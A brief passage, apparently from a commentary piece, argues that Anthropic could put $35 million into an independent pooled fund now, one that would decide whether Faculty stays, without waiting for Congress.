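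Anthropic has said that in the long term, funding "should come from pooled or government sources". It could pay its $35 million into an independent fund now, without waiting for Congress, and let the fund decide whether Faculty stays.
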